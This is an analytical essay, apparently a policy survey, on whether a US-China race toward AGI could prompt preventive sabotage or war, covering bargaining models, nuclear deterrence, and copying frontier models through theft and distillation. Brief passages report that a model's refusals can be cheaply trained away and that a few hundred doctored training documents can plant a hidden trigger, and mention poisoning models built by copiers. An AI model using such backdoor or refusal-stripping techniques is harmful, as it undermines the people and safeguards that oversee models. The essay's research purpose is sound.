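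Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation. With the payoffs above, a country that breaks a truce gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year if its victim retaliates permanently. Breaking the truce would then leave any government that gives next year more than a third of the weight it gives this year worse off.

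However, retaliation deters an attack only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. If one successful round of sabotage could put a country far enough ahead to build a weapon nobody could counter, it might never suffer the losses that retaliation would bring. Preemptive strikes create a similar problem, because a country that waits may lose the ability to respond and therefore has a reason to strike first.

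*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model of a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a state that can retaliate is fairly safe if it waits, and the more destructive a war would be, the more a state needs to gain before it will strike first. In the model of the AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, so waiting does not protect it. Waiting also does not make a global catastrophe less likely, because the rival will race anyway. The size of the possible catastrophe therefore does not affect the decision to race. The model does not include attacks, but a state that can neither wait safely nor win the race would have few other options. This argument depends on the assumption that AGI gives its first owner total dominance, which defenders of nuclear deterrence dispute.

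Katzke and Futerman see the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would prefer shared restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. Suppose that, in the example, the danger of an uncontrolled AI or a wider war lowered the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 5 to 3. A country that expected cooperation would then cooperate too, because mutual cooperation is worth 4. But a country that expected sabotage would still choose sabotage. Either outcome could last, and which one the two countries reached would depend on what each expected the other to do.

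Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race or pause, and works out how harmful superintelligence would have to be before pausing served their interests. Root himself finds that cooperation could become possible once he adds shared risks to the game, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is, which none of these games can settle.

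### Could the leader promise restraint?

The leader might try to remove the motive for an attack by promising not to misuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a narrow promise of this kind believable, namely that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival.

A state's public promise is believable if breaking it would hurt the state more than it helped. But the leader in AI could dominate every rival by breaking its promise, and the usual penalties look small by comparison. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might hardly need their cooperation.

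Spending a large sum in advance would not do much to reassure China either. In many disputes, a state can prove it is serious by spending money that a bluffer would not spend. But an American government that secretly planned to dominate China would have even more to gain from finishing its AI than a peaceful one, so it would be at least as eager to avoid an attack. It would be willing to spend the same amount, so China would learn nothing from the payment.

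Intentions can also change, since people who acquire enormous power may find new uses for it. Even if China knew exactly what American leaders want today, it could not know what they or their successors will want later. Pointing out that private companies build the models would do little to reassure China. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

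A stronger method would be to make the promise hard to break. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, though even a huge sum by today's standards might matter little to a country made far richer by AI. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's internal parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret models, and that the approved ones would not help build successors without the same limits.

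These difficulties are worst if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. But as Patell and Guest point out, China may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that an American government would use it to threaten China's survival. China may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only needs to hold until then. The more doubt China has, the less reassurance it takes to prevent an attack.

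The bargaining model gives some idea of how much doubt is enough to hold the lagging state back. In the one-year example with the lower costs, attacking was certain to be the better choice only if the lagging state put the chance of the 40-point fall above two-thirds. A government that was 80 percent sure AI could produce such a fall, and 80 percent sure the leader would then achieve it, would put the chance at 64 percent, just below that threshold. But if the leader can dictate terms after the shift, the threshold drops to one in six, and doubt would do far less to prevent an attack.

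A promise never to threaten the lagging state's survival would also do little to ease its fear of a bad peace. The United States could keep that promise to China and still use its new strength to get its way on trade, technology and Taiwan.

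## The case that nuclear weapons keep the loss of power too small

A lagging state may not need to trust the leader's promises if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to destroy the leader's cities in return. Strategists call this protection a second-strike capability. James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to remove it.

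Many writers on AI expect that even states with nuclear weapons would lose a great deal of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the line in describing the view that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

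Fearon means his argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence. He objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because on that assumption every threat is possible and the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research at once. He instead asks what even a superintelligence would find hard.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Until 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The outcome of a war depended on each side's soldiers, weapons and economy. Fearon compares such wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if the stronger side cares less about the result.

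Nuclear weapons let a state destroy cities without winning a battle first. According to this argument, when both sides can do this, a serious crisis is like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

North Korea is his main example. It has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. In the past it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by either country. Now its nuclear arsenal makes an invasion too dangerous, since Kim Jong Un would probably risk far more to stay in power than any outsider would to remove him. Even with its superiority, the United States has not persuaded him to stop building nuclear weapons.

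If wealth on that scale adds so little power, an AI boom that made the United States several times richer than China might not add much more. The leader still could not simply seize the lagging state's capital. War would remain possible, and Fearon thinks it is more likely the more intensely both sides care about what they are disputing, as they do over Taiwan.

### The effect on the bargaining model

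In the one-year example, AI cut the lagging state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 10 percent. Those odds apply to a war decided by military strength. Between nuclear powers, a state gets its way mostly by accepting more risk of nuclear war than its opponent will, and the leader's AI does not change how much a rival government cares about its own survival.

Suppose the lagging state's chance of winning a war falls only from 50 to 45 percent. With d at 0.9, p1 − d·p2 is 0.5 − 0.405, or 0.095. If each side would lose a tenth of the stakes by fighting, attacking is certain to be the better choice above 0.29, or above 0.11 if the leader can dictate terms. Since 0.095 is below both thresholds, the lagging state does better to wait.

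A general war between nuclear powers would also destroy far more than a tenth of what each side values. A state with an even chance of winning would do better to concede everything than to fight a war that destroys more than half of what it values. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war both by shrinking the shift in power and by making war more destructive.

Under the lower threshold, the first effect is only slightly too small to make an attack worthwhile. A fall of seven points instead of five would be enough. Fearon's conclusion therefore holds only if AI leaves the lagging state's deterrent almost as good as it was.

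### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

According to Fearon, AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by enabling a successful disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense. He thinks both are unlikely, and has several reasons for doubting that such a strike would become possible.

An attacker cannot predict a choice that the defender makes at random. Fearon imagines a general who chooses among lines of attack by tossing coins in private. Even a superintelligence could not foresee the choice, because it would lack the physical details of the toss. A crew moving a missile launcher between hiding places could choose its next hiding place the same way.

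The attacker would also have to find and destroy submarines, launchers on trucks, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment, through thousands of steps that might each fail. If a plan required 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but steps in real plans are rarely 99.9 percent reliable.

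And nobody could rehearse it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula that helps to explain why this matters. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the strike itself. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we leave out I for simplicity, a state that is 90 percent sure of success needs a prize worth at least a ninth of the damage it risks, while one that is 99 percent sure needs only a ninety-ninth. The decision depends heavily on which probability is right, and no government could tell without tests. Simulations would not settle the question, because they would rest on guesses about what the enemy is hiding.

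The defender can make all this harder by using decoys, which are often cheap, and by putting weapons in unusual places. Fearon mentions the seabed, distant orbits and the attacker's own territory. He also relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that missile submarines could operate in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies could not follow.

Fearon argues that states can guard against hacking that would stop them from ordering a launch. They can air-gap their command systems, or isolate them from outside networks, and protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Any loss of communications would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if such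 an AI existed.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach similar conclusions in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", which they discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. But the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a launch if the country has been destroyed.

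### Whether computers can lift the fog of war

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that even very powerful computers cannot be relied on to make a battlefield transparent. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two main reasons in a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

The first is that some of the data will be false. A satellite image may show a dummy launcher, or an intercepted message may be a trick. To decide which reports to discount, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and any data used to build that theory may be false too.

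The second reason comes from the theory of computation. Many different arrangements of the enemy's forces could produce the same sensor readings. If each of 100 sightings could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10^30 combinations. More sensors would rule some out but would also add data to reconcile. In the worst case, the computing needed grows faster than anyone can supply it. Launchers move every few hours, so an answer that takes years would be useless.

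Lin admires the book but points out that this result concerns the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and computers can often find an approximate answer quickly. This is a serious weakness if the argument rests on the theorem alone. But an approximate answer may not be enough for a disarming strike. Locating nine launchers in ten would be a great help in a conventional war, but in a disarming strike the remaining launchers could still be used to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The defender also has a strong incentive to make the attacker's computational problem hard.

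AI can help the defender deceive an attacker. According to Geist, AI may be so good at deception that it becomes what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine". The defender can test its decoys on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess how they work.

Past forecasts also justify some caution. In 1996 the US Air Force chief of staff predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period is over, and mobile missile launchers are still very hard to find.

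### Submarines and missile shields

Submarines are the hardest part of most arsenals to destroy, and each can carry up to about 200 warheads, so missing even one could be fatal for an attacker. They are also hard to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. Winter-Levy thinks that AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but that covering the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and that the submarines' owners could jam or fool the sensors.

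Even an attacker who finds a mobile launcher may fail to destroy it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the attacker must still pass the location to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive. By then the launcher may have moved.

*Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) illustrates the physical limits on submarine detection. Nuclear reactors release antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater almost unhindered. Hallsjö calculated that a 20,000-ton detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would register fewer than two of them, on average, from a submarine passing three kilometers away. It would detect about half of such passages, and better software could do little to improve that because the signal is so small. Similar performance across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take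 about 133 detectors of that size.

A near-perfect missile defense looks no easier to build. Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can also add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight.

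A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a state facing a perfect missile defense could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans, apparently in part because of American missile defenses.

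*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that this could change. Pimpale argues that nuclear arsenals have been protected because countering them is so expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender always loses a spending race. But if AI does most of the engineering and cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a state with a large AI lead might afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that spot submarines from their wakes, and underwater drones to follow them.

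This avoids much of Fearon's argument, because the leader would not need a miraculous invention. The tenfold saving is doubtful, though. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. Removing both would cut costs only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to save between two-thirds and four-fifths of what they spend on making and launching rockets, which includes a good deal of physical work and materials. Even with a tenfold saving, the $3.5 trillion shield would cost $350 billion and would not stop a Russian attack.

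The reversal also requires that the lagging state's costs not fall. If that state is only months behind, its own AI should soon make its missiles and decoys cheaper too.

### Weakness before repair

Fearon concedes that AI might weaken states' current forces. He expects states to respond by building more weapons or changing how they operate their forces, and he accepts that this arms race would be costly and dangerous. His argument is weakest on whether states would make these changes in time.

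In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet warn that AI might find weaknesses in the American arsenal much faster than the United States can build new weapons or modify old ones. All three work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Construction of the first submarine in the new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. The three think preparing many different ways to deliver a weapon is safer than trying to patch the existing ones.

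Some countermeasures are much quicker and don't require advanced AI, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. But a state first has to know that it has become vulnerable. A missile shield in orbit would be visible for years before it was ready, whereas software that finds launchers in pictures the leader already collects might give no outward sign. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore worry about temporary windows of vulnerability if AI advances faster than states adapt. Something similar happened in the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, so for a time the US Navy could track them unusually well, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

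Even a partial improvement in the leading state's ability to limit its losses in a nuclear war could matter. Many scholars think it makes little difference whether such a war would destroy two American cities or 20, since either would deter any sane president, but American policy has long treated the difference as important. If the policy is right, the improvement would lead the leading state to bid higher in Fearon's auction, and the lagging state's prospects would fall even though some of its weapons survived.

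### Losses short of conquest

Fearon's 2025 essay mainly shows that nobody could safely conquer a nuclear power. A nuclear power would still fear a bad peace, because its trade, technology, influence and disputed territory would be at risk.

Fearon answers that states can also use nuclear threats to resist coercion when the issue is important enough. He accepts that AI could help a state take or hold territory that matters less, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh. A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe over issues like these, but they are also rarely worth a preventive war against a nuclear power.

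For a rough estimate from the model, suppose the leader's AI produces the full 40-point fall, but only over a fifth of what is at stake, because nuclear weapons protect the rest. Averaged over all the stakes, the fall is eight points, from 50 to 42 percent. If the leader can dictate terms, that is just enough to justify an attack when war costs the lagging state a tenth of the stakes. If war costs it more than about 22 percent, an attack is no longer justified.

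The case is harder to make for a government that fears losing power at home. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda and subversion more effective, mainly by spreading distrust. This could endanger the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, which is as vital to it as territory. A nuclear arsenal that deters invasion gives the party no obvious way to deter a campaign that slowly erodes public trust, especially if it can't prove who is responsible.

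### When a false belief is enough

Even if Fearon is right about disarming strikes, a government may still believe that one is coming. Mueller worries about this, as does Miles Brundage, who warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that such a government may feel it has to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear forces might undermine deterrence.

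According to Horowitz, people often overrate a new technology at first, then distrust it after it has become reliable. Early on, a lagging state might therefore overestimate the leader's AI. The leader might overestimate it too and become reckless.

The more damage war would do to the lagging state, the more likely the loss of its deterrent must be before attacking is rational. Suppose that losing the deterrent would cause the full 40-point fall, and that the leader could then dictate terms. The earlier threshold of one in six assumed that war would do the lagging state damage equal to a tenth of the stakes. If the damage is three-tenths, the chance of losing the deterrent has to exceed 44 percent. At four-tenths, attacking is not the better choice even if the loss is certain, because fighting now is worth only 0.10 and the leader can offer that much in the first year alone. An attack on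 a nuclear-armed leader would do the attacker less damage than this only if the fighting stayed limited.

A frightened state would normally have less drastic options than an attack, such as dispersing its launchers or building more of them. Winter-Levy notes that a government worried about its command network might also let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, which would make an accident more likely. And if Pimpale is right about costs, adding weapons would work only for a time, because the leader could counter each one for less than it cost to build. The lagging state would then have a reason to attack the AI program itself before the leader had trained the systems that would let it counter those weapons so cheaply.

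## The case that copying the leader beats attacking it

A lagging state that expects to have the leader's new systems within months has much less reason to attack. Karl Mueller raises this possibility for China in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to be better at using it. They would then rather have spies in American labs than see the labs destroyed. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

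Some evidence about Chinese policy fits this. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly to boost a wide range of industries and are not trying to achieve AGI. Their aims could change if AGI looked close and the Americans looked unlikely to share it.

An attack would also damage what the lagging state hopes to copy. Destroying a data center cuts off the models running there, and afterwards the leader would probably ban suspicious customers and guard its labs like weapons sites. Even a quiet cyberattack puts copying at risk, because using hidden access to a lab's network for sabotage is more likely to reveal that access than using it for spying.

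The benefits of copying the leader only restrain a state that expects to go on copying. A state that had already stolen the leader's best model might prefer to wreck the leader's own copies and take the lead.

### How much copying has to achieve

In the one-year example with the lower costs, the lagging state's chance of winning a war fell from 50 to 10 percent and attack paid, because the left side of the condition was 0.41 and the threshold was 0.29. Suppose that copying keeps the later chance at 30 percent instead. The left side becomes

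0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.23,

which is below the threshold. Fighting now is still worth 0.40 to the lagging state, but the best credible peace is worth 0.46 instead of 0.28.

So copying can prevent an attack without closing the gap. It only has to keep the later chance above about 23 percent if the leader offers generous terms, or about 43 percent if the leader can dictate them. Copying that only partly works therefore prevents an attack only if the lagging state keeps some bargaining power.

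The lagging state also has to decide before it knows whether copying will work. Suppose it would have a 30 percent chance of winning if copying succeeded and a 10 percent chance if copying failed. Even on the generous terms, attacking is better if the state thinks copying has less than a two-thirds chance of success.

The loss of access also adds to the lagging state's losses from attacking. If those losses came to more than 22 percent of the stakes instead of 10, the leader could offer the lagging state a better deal than war even with the full 40-point fall.

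### What each route transfers

The cheapest way to copy the leader is to learn from the papers it publishes and download its open-weight models, which are finished products. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models, up from three months in October 2025. China gains less from this route than it might seem, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models themselves. A country with a much weaker AI industry, such as Russia, could gain far more.

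Hiring a rival's researchers brings over knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising experiments failed. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party had tempted or coerced AI researchers to move to China. But their knowledge goes out of date, and they can't bring their old employer's computers with them.

A state that steals algorithmic ideas still needs chips to use them, so the theft removes one source of the leader's advantage but not its lead in chips. A training method that halves the computing power needed for a given result helps the thief as much as doubling its chips would. But the leader has the method too, so if it began with nine times the thief's computing power, it still has nine times as much.

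A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever steals them can run the model at full strength without paying to train it, so weight theft is the most complete form of transfer. But it transfers only one model, and the thief still has to work out how to build the next one or steal again. Delaney points out that if a lagging state could keep stealing weights deep into an intelligence explosion, the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate it.

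### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy a strong model's abilities without access to its weights. The developer sends questions to the strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains where this fits into training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge number of documents. Developers then refine it, partly by having it imitate good solutions and partly by rewarding it for solving hard problems. A teacher model can help at every stage by writing training examples, showing its reasoning step by step, removing bad data and grading the student's attempts. Grading matters more as the work gets harder, because any program can check a sum but only a very capable model can judge whether a large program has been translated correctly into another programming language.

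A small number of answers from a leader's model can provide reusable training data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They trained an Alibaba model on these examples and could reuse them without going back to o1.

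The student learns only from the teacher's output, so some abilities transfer better than others. A solution to a math problem or a software fix is a complete example of the skill, and the developer can test it and discard it if it is wrong. Judgment that shows up only over weeks of work is harder to pass on, and so is reasoning that the teacher's owner hides, as many American companies now do. The student also gets no practice on kinds of problems that nobody thought to ask about.

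This might explain why CNAS finds that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science, mathematics and programming than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. But Chinese companies may instead have put more of their limited resources into useful skills. Test scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How much of China's progress is copied

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies had taken billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. Moonshot, for example, took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, according to the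 agencies.

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. This inference is weak because a huge campaign shows that a company badly wanted the data, not how much the data improved its models. Some details are also confused. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

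The evidence on quantity is better. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these came to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate. If the three companies split the Claude tokens equally, each would have about eight to 21 times as many as that, which is a lot but well short of the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS describes.

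To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. The people best placed to know disagree about the effect. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

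Both sides have a stake in their answer, but they agree that copies are incomplete. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April 2026 White House memo that also concludes that the copiers can't reproduce the full abilities of American models.

China has kept pace since 2023 while both countries' models improved enormously, which is consistent with successful copying. Small changes in the estimated gap deserve little weight. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the gap in months depends on whether an analyst compares the lagging model with the next stronger rival, the next weaker one, or a smooth line through them all, because companies release models at irregular intervals and rarely with identical scores.

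Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to keep reaching milestones close together. They add that uncertainty about how long any lead will last should discourage drastic action. But the gap would also stay steady if Chinese labs were advancing at the same speed without copying the leader, in which case they could keep up even if the leader shut them out.

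The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China no longer trails safely by six months in cybersecurity. It relied on an American lab's report that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is not much less than six, so the example is little evidence of whether the lag is shrinking. But Z.AI produced a comparable model even though most customers could never query Mythos Preview, perhaps with help from the weaker American models that the security agencies say it distilled.

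### Where copying stops working

How long a lagging state can rely on copying depends on what makes a frontier model good. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a world where rivals can quickly copy breakthroughs with one where the frontier depends on hardware, expertise and data that are hard to reproduce. At the moment, rivals seem able to copy models fairly quickly, but chips still seem hard to reproduce.

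Delaney thinks the shortage of chips might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. That would depend largely on what China used them for. A fairly small number of copies might be enough to search an enemy's software for weaknesses, but automating research would take vastly more. Distillation eases the shortage a little, because American computers produce the training data and Chinese ones are free for other work. China still needs advanced chips, though, and on November 16, 2026, Washington announced further limits on selling them to China.

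A copier also has to trust what it has copied, which is why Lohn describes China's incentives to steal American AI as mixed. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 doctored documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger. When some of Anthropic's code leaked in 2026, it included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. American security agencies now advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

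A general might therefore refuse to use a stolen model in weapons, even if businesses were willing to use it. Copying would then help the lagging state's economy more than its chance of winning a war, and the attack condition depends on that chance. But the distrust has limits. CNAS cites evidence that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek.

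Distillation would also fail if the leader stopped selling access, because it trains the copy on the original model's answers. American companies have strong commercial reasons to sell access to their models, but a government that thought it was close to a decisive advantage might overrule them. Spying would then be the only way to copy the newest models. If AI had begun to speed up AI research by then, a lag of a few months could represent as much progress as a lag of years does today.

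Finally, a state that relies on copying stays behind. The researchers in Shanghai warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The Chinese government may not accept that position for long. The House Select Committee on China argues in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing wants control of every layer of AI technology, in part to strengthen its military. If so, fast following is a temporary strategy, and Chinese leaders might judge it a failure well before the gap became large.

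### When closing the routes invites attack

The United States is trying to make copying harder. Its security agencies want companies to alter answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and share what they find. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. These measures protect the American lead, but they also weaken a reason for China not to attack.

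In the example, the leader could end up worse off by blocking copying. While copying works, there is peace, and the leader's share is worth 0.54 on the most generous credible terms. If the leader closes the routes for copying, the lagging state's chance of winning a later war drops to 10 percent, so it attacks now. The leader then gets 0.40, its value for a war fought now.

But if the leader closes the routes and the lagging state does nothing, the leader's share rises to 0.72 on the same generous terms. With these figures, closing them leaves the leader better off on average as long as the chance of attack is below about 56 percent. An American government confident in its nuclear deterrent would put the chance much lower and see no reason to be lenient about copying. But war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than the tenth of the stakes assumed here, so even a much smaller chance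 of war ought to make that government hesitate.

Securing a whole industry takes time, and China would probably notice companies tightening their defenses. It would learn that copying was about to fail at a time when its military position was still fairly good. According to the bargaining model, that is when a declining state is most dangerous. But China might respond by stealing as much as possible before the defenses were in place, and it would lose much less that way than in a war.

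Delaney suggests that people who want the threat of sabotage to slow both countries down should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. He argues that rivals could then see what a project was doing and disrupt it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. Weaker security would also preserve the option of fast following, because theft would remain possible. But a lab can't easily let Chinese spies steal its models while keeping everyone else out. Criminals and terrorists might get them too, which would do nothing to reassure Beijing.

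The leader could share its technology openly instead. Mueller warns that this may calm a rival's suspicions but also makes the rival better able to attack. He thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behavior. Paid access to a model on the leader's own computers fits that description because the leader can withdraw it, which it couldn't do with model weights it had already shared. But being revocable also makes access a poor guarantee, because the lagging state would have to trust the leader to keep the service running after the power shift, when the leader would no longer have much reason to.

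Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also launch a preventive attack, to keep its advantage. The copying that reassures the lagging state could give the leader this motive, especially if the lagging state had enough chips to pull ahead.

American advice about copying changes depending on which country is behind. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS advises the United States to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, and also to make sure that American technology does not help China's AI development. Both recommendations serve American advantage, but the first implies that copying is a reasonable response to falling behind, and the second would deny China that response.

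The United States would have one great advantage as a copier, plenty of computing power to run whatever it stole, but it would be out of practice at stealing. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, has pointed out that American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organized to gather technological secrets. Openly released models might not help much either. Chinese companies now give away many of their best models, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

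## The case for using the threat of sabotage to limit the shift

In the model so far, neither state controls the power shift. But a government can choose how far to push its AI program. If it knows that going too far will bring an attack, it has a reason to stop earlier, which would make the attack unnecessary.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have modeled this choice. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro points out that economic growth rarely produces large, rapid power shifts, and that most come from military investments that a government decides to make. In the model, if rivals could see that decision perfectly, the government would expect them to attack if it invested, so it would not invest and peace would always hold. War becomes possible only when rivals are unsure what the government has decided.

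MAIM applies similar reasoning to AI, with sabotage in place of war.

### How far the leader could go

In the one-year example with the lower costs, the leader can cut the lagging state's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 23 percent before the lagging state is certain to gain by attacking. If the leader cuts it to 10 percent, it provokes an attack and can expect 0.40 from the war. If it stops just above 23 percent, it can prevent the attack by giving the lagging state all the benefits this year and a third of them from then on. That deal is worth 0.40 to the lagging state, the same as attacking, and leaves the leader with 0.60.

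If the leader can dictate terms after the shift, it has to stop much sooner, at about 43 percent, but it still ends up with 0.60. The lagging state can always get 0.40 by attacking today, so no peaceful path can be worth more than 0.60 to the leader, however strong its AI becomes.

The hard part is keeping the leader at the limit. Suppose the leader stops at 23 percent for a year and then goes on to 10 percent. At 23 percent, an attack is worth only 0.13 to the lagging state, and the leader can offer it a peace worth up to 0.28, so the lagging state will not fight. But the lagging state can foresee this from the start. As in the earlier two-year decline from 50 to 10 percent, peace can be worth at most 0.35 to it and an immediate attack is worth 0.40, so it attacks at once.

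So a threat of general war can't limit the shift for long, because it weakens as the lagging state does. Either the leader has to give up the means of going further, or the lagging state needs a threat that still works when it could no longer win a war.

### Giving up the means

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't trade away some of its future strength. In his model, two states bargain over a territory in two successive periods. If they can bargain only over the territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in Fearon and Powell. War never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been, if they can also bargain over military resources, where each side's share in one period sets its chance of winning in the next. This works because a state can't fight with ships it has scrapped, whereas it could break a promise to be gentle once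 it is strong.

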